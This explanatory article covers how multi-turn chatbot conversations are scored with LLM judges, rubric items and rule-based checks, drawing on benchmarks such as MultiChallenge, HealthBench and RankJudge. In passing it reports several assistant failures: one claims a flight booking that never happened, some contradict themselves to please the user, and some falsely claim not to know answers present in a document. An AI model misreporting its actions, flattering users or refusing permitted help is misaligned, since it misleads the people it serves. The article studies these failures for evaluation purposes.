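# Scoring multi-turn LLM dialogue with LLM judges and rule-based checks

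## What does it take to score a conversation with a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in reply to text. Most people use one through a chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, where they write a message, read the reply and write again. Developers need to know whether a new version of an assistant handles these conversations better than the old one, and researchers want to compare different assistants. Both have to score thousands of conversations, and human graders are too slow and expensive, so software does much of the grading. A second language model can read the conversation and judge it, an ordinary program can check the text against fixed rules, and many evaluations use both.

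A turn is one user message together with the assistant's reply to it. The conversation history is everything before the reply under review, including any system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the assistant before the user's first message). Early tests of language models mostly scored a single reply to a single prompt, with no history. Conversations are harder to score because a reply can answer the latest message well and still be wrong given the history.

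### A good reply that fails

In an invented example, a user is planning a dinner. In turn 1 the user asks for a main course and says that every reply must stay under 80 words and that one guest is allergic to sesame. The assistant suggests roast chicken with lemon and potatoes, in 50 words. In turn 2 the user asks for an invitation for Saturday at seven, and the assistant writes a friendly one in 40 words. In turn 3 the user asks for a dip to serve with bread before the meal, and the assistant gives a recipe for hummus. The quantities are right, the tone is warm, and the reply includes a tip for a smoother texture. But it is 120 words long, and the ingredients include tahini, which is ground sesame.

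A grader who saw only turn 3 would give this reply high marks and miss two failures, one of which could put a guest in hospital. Spotting either failure requires having read turn 1.

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026), a proposed method for scoring dialogue automatically, requires any evaluator to catch failures of this kind, where a reply looks acceptable alone but the sequence of replies does not. It lists six types of failure. A reply can contradict an earlier statement, change an earlier number, reverse an earlier relation ("increases" becomes "decreases"), drift off topic, miss the current question, or silently drop an earlier constraint, as the hummus recipe does. Only missing the current question can be detected reliably without the conversation history.

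Real tests include items similar to the dinner example. In one from *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, a user looking for an Italian restaurant in Chicago mentions in passing that his girlfriend has nut allergies, and later asks for dessert recipes. In such items, the user's final message never directly refers to the earlier fact, so the model has to infer that it matters.

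### The last reply, every reply or the whole conversation

*MultiChallenge* scores only the last reply. Each of its 273 items is a history of up to ten turns that ends with a user message, and the model passes or fails on its answer to that message. Scoring one reply takes little work, and the item's writer knows in advance what is likely to go wrong. But earlier replies don't count, so if the assistant had put the wrong day in the dinner invitation, a score for turn 3 would not reflect the mistake.

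The benchmark also illustrates how a score depends on the judge and the test items. In January 2025 the best model reached 41.4%, while a more recent Scale Labs leaderboard lists GPT 6.1 Sol at about 82%. Models improved in between, but *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) also reports a new judge model and 54 revised items, so the two figures were not measured in quite the same way.

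Scoring every reply shows where a conversation failed, which helps whoever has to fix it. It also requires deciding how much of the conversation the grader reads with each reply. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) paired each chatbot reply with only the user message just before it, and had a language model rate each pair for safety. On average, these ratings were close to ratings of the full conversations, but an average can hide the rare reply that is harmful only because of something the user wrote much earlier. The paper acknowledges that its turn scores cannot capture how earlier context changes a reply's meaning. A grader that sees only these pairs would pass the hummus recipe. Giving the grader the full history with each reply would fix this, but the grader would then have to read much more text.

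A score should also cover the conversation as a whole. In their survey *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that an assistant may answer each question correctly and still fail overall because its replies are confusing or inconsistent with each other. If the assistant can also take actions, the score should include their results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript from the outcome, since an assistant may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

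A whole-conversation score also needs a rule for combining its parts. Two of the three dinner replies are fine, so an average gives 67%, while a rule that every reply must pass gives zero. The average seems fairer when the fault is a clumsy sentence, but zero seems fairer when it involves an allergy.

### Fixed histories and simulated users

Evaluators get conversations in one of two ways. With a fixed history, they write or collect the earlier turns in advance and the model adds a reply. In a live exchange, a user responds to each of the model's replies. Hiring thousands of real users is hard, so evaluators often use a simulated user, a second language model instructed to play a user with particular goals and knowledge.

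In *Beyond Single-Turn*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) call an evaluation static if the model's reply has no influence on what the user writes next, and interactive if it does. MT-Bench, a widely used set of 80 two-turn dialogues, is mostly static.

In the dinner example, a fixed history would give every assistant the same first two turns and the same request for a dip, so their replies would be easy to compare. In a live exchange, one assistant might ask in turn 1 how severe the allergy is, get an answer, and avoid tahini altogether. Scoring with a fixed history gives no credit for this useful behavior.

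Another weakness of fixed histories is that the model continues from replies it did not write. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of conversations in which the assistant calls outside software, acknowledges that this differs from real use, where a model builds on its own earlier replies, including any mistakes. A live exchange lets the model do this, but it requires a simulated user, who can also make mistakes and may not behave much like a person.

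The best-known finding from live exchanges comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which split 600 single-message tasks, including programming and school mathematics problems, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, a boy wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. The simulated user first asks only how long it will be before he is ready, and supplies the numbers in later turns. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores fell by an average of 39% compared with the same tasks in one message. Rewording was not the main cause, since the models kept about 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces at once as a list.

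Most of the loss was in reliability. The researchers ran each task ten times. A model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) dropped by 16% on average, while the gap between its best and worst runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) grew by 112%. Models tended to guess at missing details early and then build on the guess. Because scores vary this much between runs, a single run of a task is weak evidence about the model.

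The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) gave the work an Outstanding Paper award. The models it tested are now old, but newer ones show the same effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison on five models and found losses from 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 0.224 (Qwen3-14B) on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect does not look permanent, since the training method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75 to 100% of the gap. It is also unclear whether length itself causes the loss. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, note that Laban and colleagues never isolated length, and found in their own tests of three small models that longer conversations often left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

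### People, judges and programs

People, LLM judges and rule-based checks can each grade a model's reply. Human grading is slow and expensive, but it is the usual standard for evaluating the other two. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output. It can handle free text and nuance, but it may give the same text different grades, and Anthropic advises calibrating it against human graders. A rule-based check is a program that returns pass or fail by a fixed rule, without using a language model. It is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it tends to reject good answers whose form its author did not foresee.

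The requirements of the dinner conversation divide unevenly among them. The 80-word limit is a verifiable constraint, meaning that a program can decide whether a reply meets it. Here the program counts 120 words and fails the reply.

Sesame is harder to check for. A program that searches the recipe for "sesame" finds nothing and passes it. Its author can add "tahini" and "halva" to the list, but the program will still miss za'atar, a spice mix that usually contains sesame seeds. The longer list also makes the program fail a safe reply that recommends sunflower seed butter "instead of tahini". An LLM judge can handle all of these cases if it can recognize the ingredients and is asked a narrow question, such as whether the recipe contains sesame in any form. A single yes-or-no criterion like this is called a rubric item. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues had people write one for every test item. For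 the nut allergy, the judge has to decide whether any suggested dessert contains nuts.

An LLM judge or a person has to score whether the invitation sounds friendly, because no rule can capture that. Whether hummus suits roast chicken is a matter of taste, and people will disagree about it. If the assistant had sent the invitation through an email tool, a program could check the outbox to confirm that the message went to every guest. Customer-service tests often mix graders in this way. In Anthropic's example of a refund request, a judge assesses empathy and clarity, while programs check that the refund went through and that the conversation took no more than ten turns.

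### Counting a grader's mistakes

Any grader that replaces people needs to be checked against them. Suppose people have accepted 90 of 100 replies and rejected 10, and that their verdicts are correct. A judge makes a false pass when it accepts a bad reply and a false fail when it rejects a good one. Here are invented counts for three judges.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good replies accepted | 90 | 90 | 86 |
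| Good replies rejected (false fails) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Bad replies rejected | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Bad replies accepted (false passes) | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Raw agreement with people | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% | 93% |

Raw agreement with people doesn't show how many bad replies a judge misses. When 90% of the replies are good, Judge A agrees with people 90% of the time by accepting everything. Judges B and C both agree 95% of the time, only five points more than A, but B accepts half of the bad replies while C accepts one in ten.

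Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if they passed and failed replies at their usual rates without reading them. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. People pass 90% of the replies and Judge B passes 95%, so by chance they would agree on 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86 of them. Their observed agreement is 0.95, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.64.

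Correcting for chance agreement can lower the figure considerably. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 judges, 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The verbal labels often attached to kappa are less helpful because papers define them differently. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) counts anything from 0.6 upward as "substantial", while *AdversaBench* (2026) calls 0.6 to 0.8 moderate.

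Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true passes that a judge accepts and the share of true fails that it rejects. For Judge B, that is the average of 100% and 50%, or 75%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Meta, argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that judges should be chosen by this measure. They describe two judges on 1,000 labeled items, 83 of them violations. The first caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second caught 47 and raised 69. The first judge caught more violations and has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%), even though its raw accuracy is lower (85% against 90%).

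Their argument is algebraic. Suppose a judge accepts a share *a* of good replies and a share *b* of bad ones. An assistant whose true pass rate is *x* then gets a measured rate of *ax* + *b*(1 − *x*). If two assistants truly differ by *d*, the measured difference is (*a* − *b*)*d*, where *a* − *b* is twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus 1. Judge B therefore measures a true gap of 10 points as 5, and Judge C measures it as about 8.6.

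Collot and colleagues also object to kappa, partly because it falls when one verdict is rare. If Judge C graded 1,000 replies of which only 10 were bad, and erred at the same rates as before, its balanced accuracy would stay at 93%, but its kappa would fall from 0.75 to about 0.27. Their other objection is that kappa measures consistency between graders rather than accuracy against the truth, which is what matters. This objection is weaker for conversations, because the "truth" is often the opinion of people who disagree with each other. Kappa at least allows a comparison between how well a judge agrees with people and how well people agree among themselves.

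Sometimes only the order of the assistants matters. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares two orderings. It is 1 when they are the same, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. If people rank five assistants and a judge swaps two neighbors, the correlation is 0.9. A judge can be wrong about many single replies and still rank the assistants well. By the algebra above, it will on average get the order right as long as it accepts good replies more often than bad ones and errs at the same rates for every assistant. If it is more lenient with one assistant than with another, the order can be wrong even when its agreement with people is high.

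## How does an LLM judge turn a conversation into a score?

An LLM judge is usually a general-purpose language model, often one that people also use as a chat assistant. To make it grade, the evaluator's program fills a prompt template with part of the conversation and grading instructions, sends it to the model, and extracts a verdict from the model's output. The program repeats this for every reply or conversation in the test and averages the verdicts.

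### From prompt to average

The judge's prompt includes some or all of the conversation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of showing GPT-4 a two-turn conversation. When each turn had its own prompt, GPT-4 had trouble locating the assistant's earlier reply and could misjudge the later one as a result. Putting the whole conversation in one prompt, with an instruction to focus on the second question, largely fixed the problem.

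The instructions and criteria come next. Zheng and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. These criteria are broad, so the judge has to decide how much each one counts and whether an allergy mentioned in turn 1 matters to any of them.

Some prompts also include a reference answer, which helps when the judge might accept a wrong answer because it looks plausible. In one bookstore problem the right total was $280, and GPT-4 got it right when asked to solve the problem. But when it judged two assistants' answers, $115 and $295, it endorsed $295. Across ten math questions, each judged twice, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Having it solve the problem before grading cut this to 6, and giving it a reference answer it had written without seeing the replies cut it to 3. Current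 models rarely fail at such sums, but evaluators still use reference answers. *MULTIVERSE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of conversations about images, supplies one for every turn. Reference answers are less useful for requests like the dinner invitation, which have many good answers.

The judge then writes a short explanation, followed by a verdict in a fixed format that a program can find, such as a number in double square brackets. A language model generates text from left to right, so the explanation can affect the verdict only if it comes first.

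Judges sometimes return output in the wrong format. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) searched malformed output for the verdict and excluded cases where they couldn't recover one. They also set the judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0 so that others could reproduce the verdicts. When they instead used the original settings of HealthBench, the OpenAI benchmark they built on, GPT-4.1 scored 0.157 on HealthBench's hardest 1,000 conversations. OpenAI had published a score of 0.16. The procedure is repeatable, at least when the judge and the template stay the same.

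The last step is to average the scores, either across all turns or within each conversation first. Averaging across all turns gives a ten-turn conversation five times the weight of a two-turn one. Averaging within each conversation first weights conversations equally, but a single bad reply then matters less in a long conversation than in a short one.

### MT-Bench, where the method took hold

MT-Bench made this procedure popular in 2023, though the benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. Zheng and colleagues wrote ten two-turn questions in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, math and coding. In one question, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 10, and a model's score was the average over all 160 replies. GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, while LLaMA-13B,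 an early Meta model, scored 2.61.

Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared replies from six models in a test of whether GPT-4 could replace human graders. On the first turn, GPT-4 preferred the same reply as a human grader 85% of the time, while two human graders agreed 81% of the time. Many later papers cite this result as evidence that an LLM judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

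But these percentages leave out ties. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, while guessing would give 33%. Agreement was close to 100% when one model was far better than the other and around 70% when the models were closely matched, which is where evaluators mostly need help.

The human graders were not necessarily right when they disagreed with GPT-4. When the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgments in these cases, they called them reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their own choice 34% of the time. The judgments may have included something the graders had missed, or they may just have been persuasive.

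MT-Bench is too easy for current models. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best ones score above 9 out of 10. MT-Bench conversations also have only two turns, so neither the assistant nor the judge ever has to use a detail from much earlier.

### Pointwise scores, pairwise comparisons and rubric items

In pointwise scoring, the judge grades one reply or conversation on its own, as GPT-4 did on a 1 to 10 scale. It gives a 7 without seeing examples of a 6 or an 8. Two replies can get the same score even though one is slightly better, and changing the judge model can shift all the scores.

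Describing each level of the scale makes the judge's task clearer. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, does this for six aspects of a conversation. Scores run from 1 to 5, and 3 is a pass. Certain serious errors require a 1, whatever else the assistant did well. If a conversation barely tested an aspect, the score defaults to 4. This gives every assistant a score for every aspect, but an assistant can then score higher on a routine conversation than on a difficult one it handled adequately.

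In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two replies or conversations and says which is better, or declares a tie. This works well when the differences are small, but the result is only relative. If two assistants both suggest hummus, the judge may prefer the one with the clearer recipe, and the verdict won't show that both replies are dangerous.

Pairwise comparison also requires many more judgments than pointwise scoring. For 20 assistants, each test question takes 190 comparisons instead of 20 grades. Zheng and colleagues also ran each comparison in both orders, because GPT-4's preference could change when the replies swapped places. With a simulated user, the two conversations may have gone in different directions by turn 3, in which case the judge is no longer comparing answers to the same request.

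On MT-Bench, pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison gave similar results. GPT-4's pointwise scores, when converted into preferences, matched its pairwise verdicts in 97% of untied first-turn cases, and both methods agreed with people 85% of the time, though pointwise scoring produced more ties.

The judge's yes or no on a rubric item is easy to check, and a failed item shows what went wrong. But someone has to write suitable items for each conversation, and anything they leave out doesn't affect the score. For example, the hummus reply would pass a rubric that covered only its tone and quantities.

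### MultiChallenge and the work done by the question

*MultiChallenge* shows how much a well-chosen rubric item can help. Its conversations test four abilities. One is following a rule the user sets at the start, such as never suggesting films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18 for a children's festival. Another is using a fact mentioned in passing, such as a girlfriend's nut allergy. A third is keeping track of versions when the user revises a document several times and then refers back to an earlier one.

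The last group tests whether an assistant contradicts itself to please the user. In one conversation, the assistant explains that the user must register an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi. The user later suggests that the only step left is to choose a book, and most leading models of the time agreed.

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues had people grade six models' replies to these conversations, then compared two ways of using an LLM judge on the same replies. When the judge read the full conversation and a description of what counts as passing or failing in the conversation's category, it agreed with the human graders only 36% of the time. Agreement rose to 93% when the judge instead got a yes-or-no question that it could answer from the last reply alone. The improvement was similar in all four categories, and the result held with either GPT-4o or Claude as the judge.

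Agreement of 36% is worse than flipping a coin. The human graders passed only about 23% of the replies, so a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. For agreement to be as low as 36%, the judge must have accepted more than half of the replies the graders failed. If it also accepted all the replies they passed, it accepted about five in six of the ones they failed.

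Given the 77% baseline, 93% agreement is good but less impressive than it sounds. If the judge passed about as many replies as people did, as the published scores suggest, it corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8.

The two judges had different tasks, however. For the nut allergy, a person had already found the allergy in the conversation and seen that it applied to the dessert request. The judge only had to check a list of ingredients for nuts. The 93% therefore measures how well a judge answers a simple question about a short text, and isn't evidence that the judge can follow a conversation.

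The experiment also changed two things at once, since the better-performing judge received a specific question and did not have to read the history. Testing a judge with both the question and the history would have shown which change mattered more. The benchmark also leaves out conversations where the judges found even the yes-or-no question too hard, which raises the 93% figure.

The 36% is probably out of date as well. When GPT-4o took the test itself, it passed only about 13% of the conversations, far below the 82% on the recent leaderboard, so newer judges may detect much more in the raw history. Recent tests of judge accuracy are a better guide to what newer judges can do.

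Good questions take time to write. Even when language models had drafted the conversation, people needed an average of 74 minutes to finish each test item, compared with 154 minutes when they started from scratch. The method also works best with a fixed conversation history, because the author has to know what it contains before writing the question.

### Several items for one reply

One yes-or-no question is often not enough to score a conversation. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) extends the benchmark to speech, with 452 recorded conversations and 1,712 rubric items, or nearly four per conversation. Some items depend on sounds, such as heavy rain in the background before the user asks what to wear. Others depend on spoken corrections, as when a user orders four yucca plants and immediately changes the order to six. The assistant receives the user's messages as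 audio, but the judge grades the text of the assistant's final reply.

A reply passes only if it meets every item. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed 54.65% of the conversations but met an average of 82.54% of the items per conversation. A benchmark can therefore look hard or fairly easy depending on which figure is reported.

The best judge agreed closely with people on single items (kappa 0.873). But small error rates add up when every item has to pass. If a judge is right on 93% of items and its errors are independent, about a quarter of conversations with four items will include at least one wrong verdict. Not every wrong verdict changes the outcome, since a reply that fails two items still fails if the judge misses one of them.

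Rubrics may also reward long replies, which have more chances to mention whatever the items require. Gosai and colleagues added items that a reply fails if it includes something unwanted, such as leather products for a user who avoids them. Models with longer replies still met more items. The researchers read replies from Google's Gemini family, which scored highest, and concluded that better understanding explained most of its lead.

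### Weighted items in HealthBench

A simple pass rate counts every rubric item equally. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, instead makes each item worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 different rubric items.

The judge reads the conversation and decides on one item per call, so grading a model on the full set takes tens of thousands of calls. The prompt, which Flathers and colleagues reprint, includes rules for several ambiguous cases. If an item has several parts, the reply must meet all of them, but it needn't include every example that follows "such as". For a negative item, the judge must report whether the fault is present, so a concise reply gets "false" on "Is overly verbose". If the judge answered "true" to mean that the reply was good, the reply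 would lose points.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) writes out the formula for one conversation:

score = (sum of the points of all items met) / (sum of all positive points)

Here is an invented rubric for the dinner conversation. It compares the hummus recipe with a 60-word white bean dip recipe that contains no sesame but doesn't mention the allergy.

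| Rubric item | Points | Hummus | White bean dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a recipe for a dip to serve with bread | 5 | met | met |
| Stays under 80 words | 3 | not met | met |
| Tells the user that the recipe is free of sesame | 2 | not met | not met |
| Includes an ingredient that contains sesame | −8 | met | not met |
| Score | | (5 − 8) / 10 = −0.3 | (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8 |

HealthBench averages a model's scores across conversations and limits the average to between 0 and 1, but it lets single conversations score below zero. If an assistant scored −0.3 in one conversation and 0.8 in another, its average would be 0.25. Raising the −0.3 to zero first would give 0.40 and hide part of the harm. Limiting the average can also hide how far below zero a model fell, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored exactly 0.000 on the 119 hard mental health conversations that Flathers and colleagues selected.

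The point values reflect a judgment about what matters. If the sesame item subtracted 4 points instead of 8, the hummus reply would score 0.1. Even with the 8-point deduction, a reply that met all three positive items but included tahini would score 0.2, so good qualities can partly make up for a dangerous one.

Other benchmarks combine items differently. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) gives half credit for partly met items in its simulated health consultations. It scores the whole conversation, so an assistant can ask one necessary question in turn 2 and another in turn 5 and get credit for both. Lee and colleagues multiply the share of items met by a pointwise quality score, so a reply that meets 70% of its items and gets 7 out of 10 for quality scores 49 out of 100. GPT-4o's average of about 50 on their benchmark therefore doesn't mean it failed half the time.

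### Hy-MultiTurn: rubric first, distractions later

People wrote the question for each *MultiChallenge* conversation as the last step of preparing it. But Ye and colleagues, at Tencent and Peking University, wrote the rubric before the conversation reached its full length. Their benchmark has 209 conversations in Chinese, with 12 to 76 turns each and 6,317 items in total.

They first record the facts that determine the right answer. In one conversation, these are that the user has a cat and that certain plants are poisonous to cats. They then write the turns that contain the information and a final question that depends on it. In turn 2 the user complains about cat hair on the couch, and in turn 45 the user asks for ten long-blooming flowers for the home and suggests lilies and roses.

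The rubric items follow from the recorded facts and the final question. The list must not include any plant toxic to cats, which rules out tulips and hyacinths as well as lilies. Other items give credit for warning the user and suggesting safe alternatives. The researchers freeze the rubric before adding between 5 and more than 40 irrelevant turns, in this case about skincare, TV dramas and yoga. They also check that no added turn changes the right answer or gives it away. In another conversation, the answer depends on the user being in seventh grade, so they reject any turn that implies the user is an adult.

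The added turns make the conversation harder for the assistant, but the judge doesn't have to search them for the relevant fact because the rubric contains it. Three judge models evaluate each item separately, with access to the history, and the benchmark averages their results. For one category, which tests exact formatting and arithmetic, a program does the scoring instead.

Each reply gets two scores. The "importance" score is the total weight of the items the reply meets divided by the total weight of all items. The "strict" score is 1 if the reply meets every item and 0 otherwise. Three of the six categories also have a gate, a check that sets both scores to zero if the reply fails it. A reply that recommends lilies to the cat owner fails the gate, however good the rest of the list is. GPT-5.5, the best of 22 model configurations, averaged 77.2% on importance but only 41.1% on the strict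 score.

This control also limits the rubric to the kinds of failure its designers planned for. Ye and colleagues checked this on real chatbot conversations that they had already filtered for likely problems. Of the 1,354 with a substantive fault, 47.5% matched one of the benchmark's six categories. Most of the others involved errors such as invented facts, failed tools or gaps in specialist knowledge, which a rubric about cats and lilies would not cover.

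## How often are LLM judges right about multi-turn conversations?

Judges did well in *MultiChallenge*, where they only had to answer a prepared question about the last reply. Results varied in three tests from 2026 that cover other kinds of judging. The best judges came close to human annotators at checking rubric items against very long records of an assistant's work. Strong judges were much better than weak ones at finding a flaw somewhere in a conversation. When rating how closely a reply matched one that a person wrote, the judge agreed only weakly with people.

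### Finding a planted flaw

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations about the same machine-learning paper, biomedical study or company annual report. GPT-5.5 wrote both conversations in each pair and planted one flaw in one of the assistant's replies. The researchers' program had picked one of seven types of flaw beforehand, so they knew the right answer without asking human graders.

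| Flaw | What the assistant does | Pairs in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Contradicts its own earlier claim, for example by turning "primary factor" into "one of several factors" | 88 |
| Evasion | Writes a reply that looks thorough but misses what the user asked for | 108 |
| Disorganization | Buries the answer among correct but less important details | 30 |
| Fabricated answer | Invents an answer that the document doesn't support | 104 |
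| Instruction forgetting | Breaks an instruction from early in the conversation | 79 |
| Missing clarification | Guesses what an ambiguous question means instead of asking | 103 |
| Unnecessary refusal | Claims not to know something that is in the document | 140 |

The sesame in the hummus recipe would count as instruction forgetting, but the recipe's length would not, because Tang and colleagues excluded length and format rules they considered too easy to check.

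The two conversations contain different questions and replies, so the judge can't find the flaw by comparing them line by line. The assistant faces a similar situation in both. For example, if the flaw is a fabricated answer, the user in the flawless conversation also asks about something the document doesn't cover, but the assistant admits it doesn't know.

The judge reads the document, both conversations and definitions of the seven flaws, and is told in its prompt that exactly one reply is flawed. It gets credit only if it correctly names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. With three turns per conversation, a random guess would be right one time in 42, compared with half the time if the judge only had to pick the better conversation.

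This rule can be harsh. In one pair, the user asks whether certain variables in an image-generation method are learned. The assistant explains what the variables do but claims it can't tell from the material whether they are involved in one step of the training, although the paper answers this directly. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, picked the right conversation and turn but got no credit because it called the flaw evasion instead of unnecessary refusal.

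The final test included 652 of the 1,200 pairs. GPT-5.5 checked its own work and rejected 379, mostly because a conversation didn't follow its plan or because a reply that should have been sound made an unsupported claim. Disorganization was the hardest flaw to plant. Of 174 attempts, 130 failed the check against the plan, usually because the reply was still clear. The researchers then dropped 118 pairs that every judge got right or every judge got wrong. They read 120 of the remaining pairs and removed 17 that were faulty or ambiguous. Finally, they cut the 34 hardest pairs, because problems were most common among the hardest.

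Some faulty pairs probably remain. The researchers read 120 pairs and found problems in 17 of them (14%). If those 120 were a random sample, as described in the main text, about 83 of the 583 unread pairs would have similar problems, and at least 49 would remain after 34 were cut. According to an appendix, however, the researchers read pairs that already looked suspicious, in which case fewer would remain.

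### What the ratings mean

Tang and colleagues report Elo ratings, best known from chess, rather than percentages. They treat each judgment as a match between a judge and a pair of conversations, which the judge wins by getting all three parts right. If the judge's rating is *J* and the pair's is *P*, the judge's estimated chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((*P* − *J*)/400)). That chance is 50% when the ratings are equal and 91% when the judge is 400 points ahead.

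Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959 points and GPT-OSS-20B came last with 762. The table uses the formula to show roughly what that gap means for two types of flaw, based on the rating of the median pair of each type.

| Judge | Rating | Missing clarification (median pair 1525) | Fabricated answer (median pair 849) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
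| GPT-OSS-20B | 762 | 1% | 38% |

These rates don't show how accurate the judges are in everyday use, because the researchers had removed the pairs that every judge solved. The ratings are meaningful only as a ranking, according to the project website, Layer 6 AI's *RankJudge*. But the gap between the two columns is informative. A judge can check an invented fact against the document, but to notice that the assistant should have asked a clarifying question, it has to recognize that the user's message had two possible meanings.

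Weak judges tended to call every flaw evasion. Only about 17% of the pairs contain that flaw, but the lowest-ranked judge reported it more than half the time, 41.6 percentage points too often. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed within 2 points of the true share for every type. Judges that were bad at naming flaws were mostly also bad at finding them. The ranking hardly changed (Spearman correlation 0.968) when Tang and colleagues stopped requiring the label, which gave credit to judges that saw the problem but mislabeled it, as GPT-OSS-20B did in the example.

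### Better prompts and a different generator

Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from the same company, ranked fifth. Tang and colleagues studied Opus 4.7's mistakes and wrote four new prompts for it. One added hints about flaws it had confused, another made it compare two or three candidate flaws before choosing, a third added decision rules, and a fourth had it answer five diagnostic questions first. None of them raised it to the level of Sonnet 4.6 or the older Opus 4.6, which both used the original prompt. The researchers conclude that the model had reached the limit of its capability and that evaluators do better to switch judges than to adjust prompts.

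That conclusion seems too strong. The researchers also point out that Opus 4.7 adjusts how long it thinks, and that it often thought too little. It produced an average of 549 tokens (words or parts of words) per pair, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 1,723. They left the thinking setting at its default for every judge. A higher setting might have helped, even though better instructions did not.

GPT-5.5's second place is also questionable, because GPT-5.5 had written and checked the conversations. When Opus 4.7 wrote a new set, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times, and the 19 judges that had written neither set kept almost the same order (Spearman correlation 0.979). The new ranking is based on only 107 pairs, but chance is unlikely to explain such large shifts for exactly the two models that changed roles.

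Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, which usually means that a judge favors its own writing over another model's. That can't explain this result, because the same model wrote both conversations in each pair. More likely, a model detects a flaw such as evasion more easily when the example matches its own concept of that flaw. Whatever the cause, a model has an advantage when it judges test cases it wrote.

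The researchers also had the judges grade the conversations in 100 of the pairs individually, on a scale from 1 to 10. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the flawless conversations over 4 points higher than the flawed ones. The difference was less than 1 point for the three weakest judges, so the average of their scores would barely drop for a flaw that greatly lowered Gemini's score.

### Matching a human reply

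Tang and colleagues used human graders only to audit their test, while Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen compared a judge with human graders throughout *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026). Their employer, the freelancing platform Upwork, hired professional scriptwriters to write hundreds of conversations of about 11 messages on average, covering tasks such as canceling a subscription or choosing a college major. The researchers hid the next message at each point in a conversation and had language models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 write a replacement.

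Five annotators compared each replacement with the scriptwriter's version, rating how similar the content was, whether the style matched, and whether the replacement was a reasonable continuation. The dataset, UPHELD, contains about 30,700 sets of five ratings.

The table shows how strongly several automatic scores correlate with these human ratings. Embedding similarity converts both replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how close the lists are. The random forest is a statistical model trained to predict the human rating from all the other scores.

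| Automatic score | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| LLM judge, yes or no with explanation | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| LLM judge, 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| LLM judge, 1 to 5 with explanation | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Random forest | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The four judge prompts reprinted in an appendix all include the scriptwriter's reply, even though the paper's abstract describes the judges as "reference-free". The judges could therefore compare each reply with the scriptwriter's, so a missing reference doesn't explain the weak correlations.

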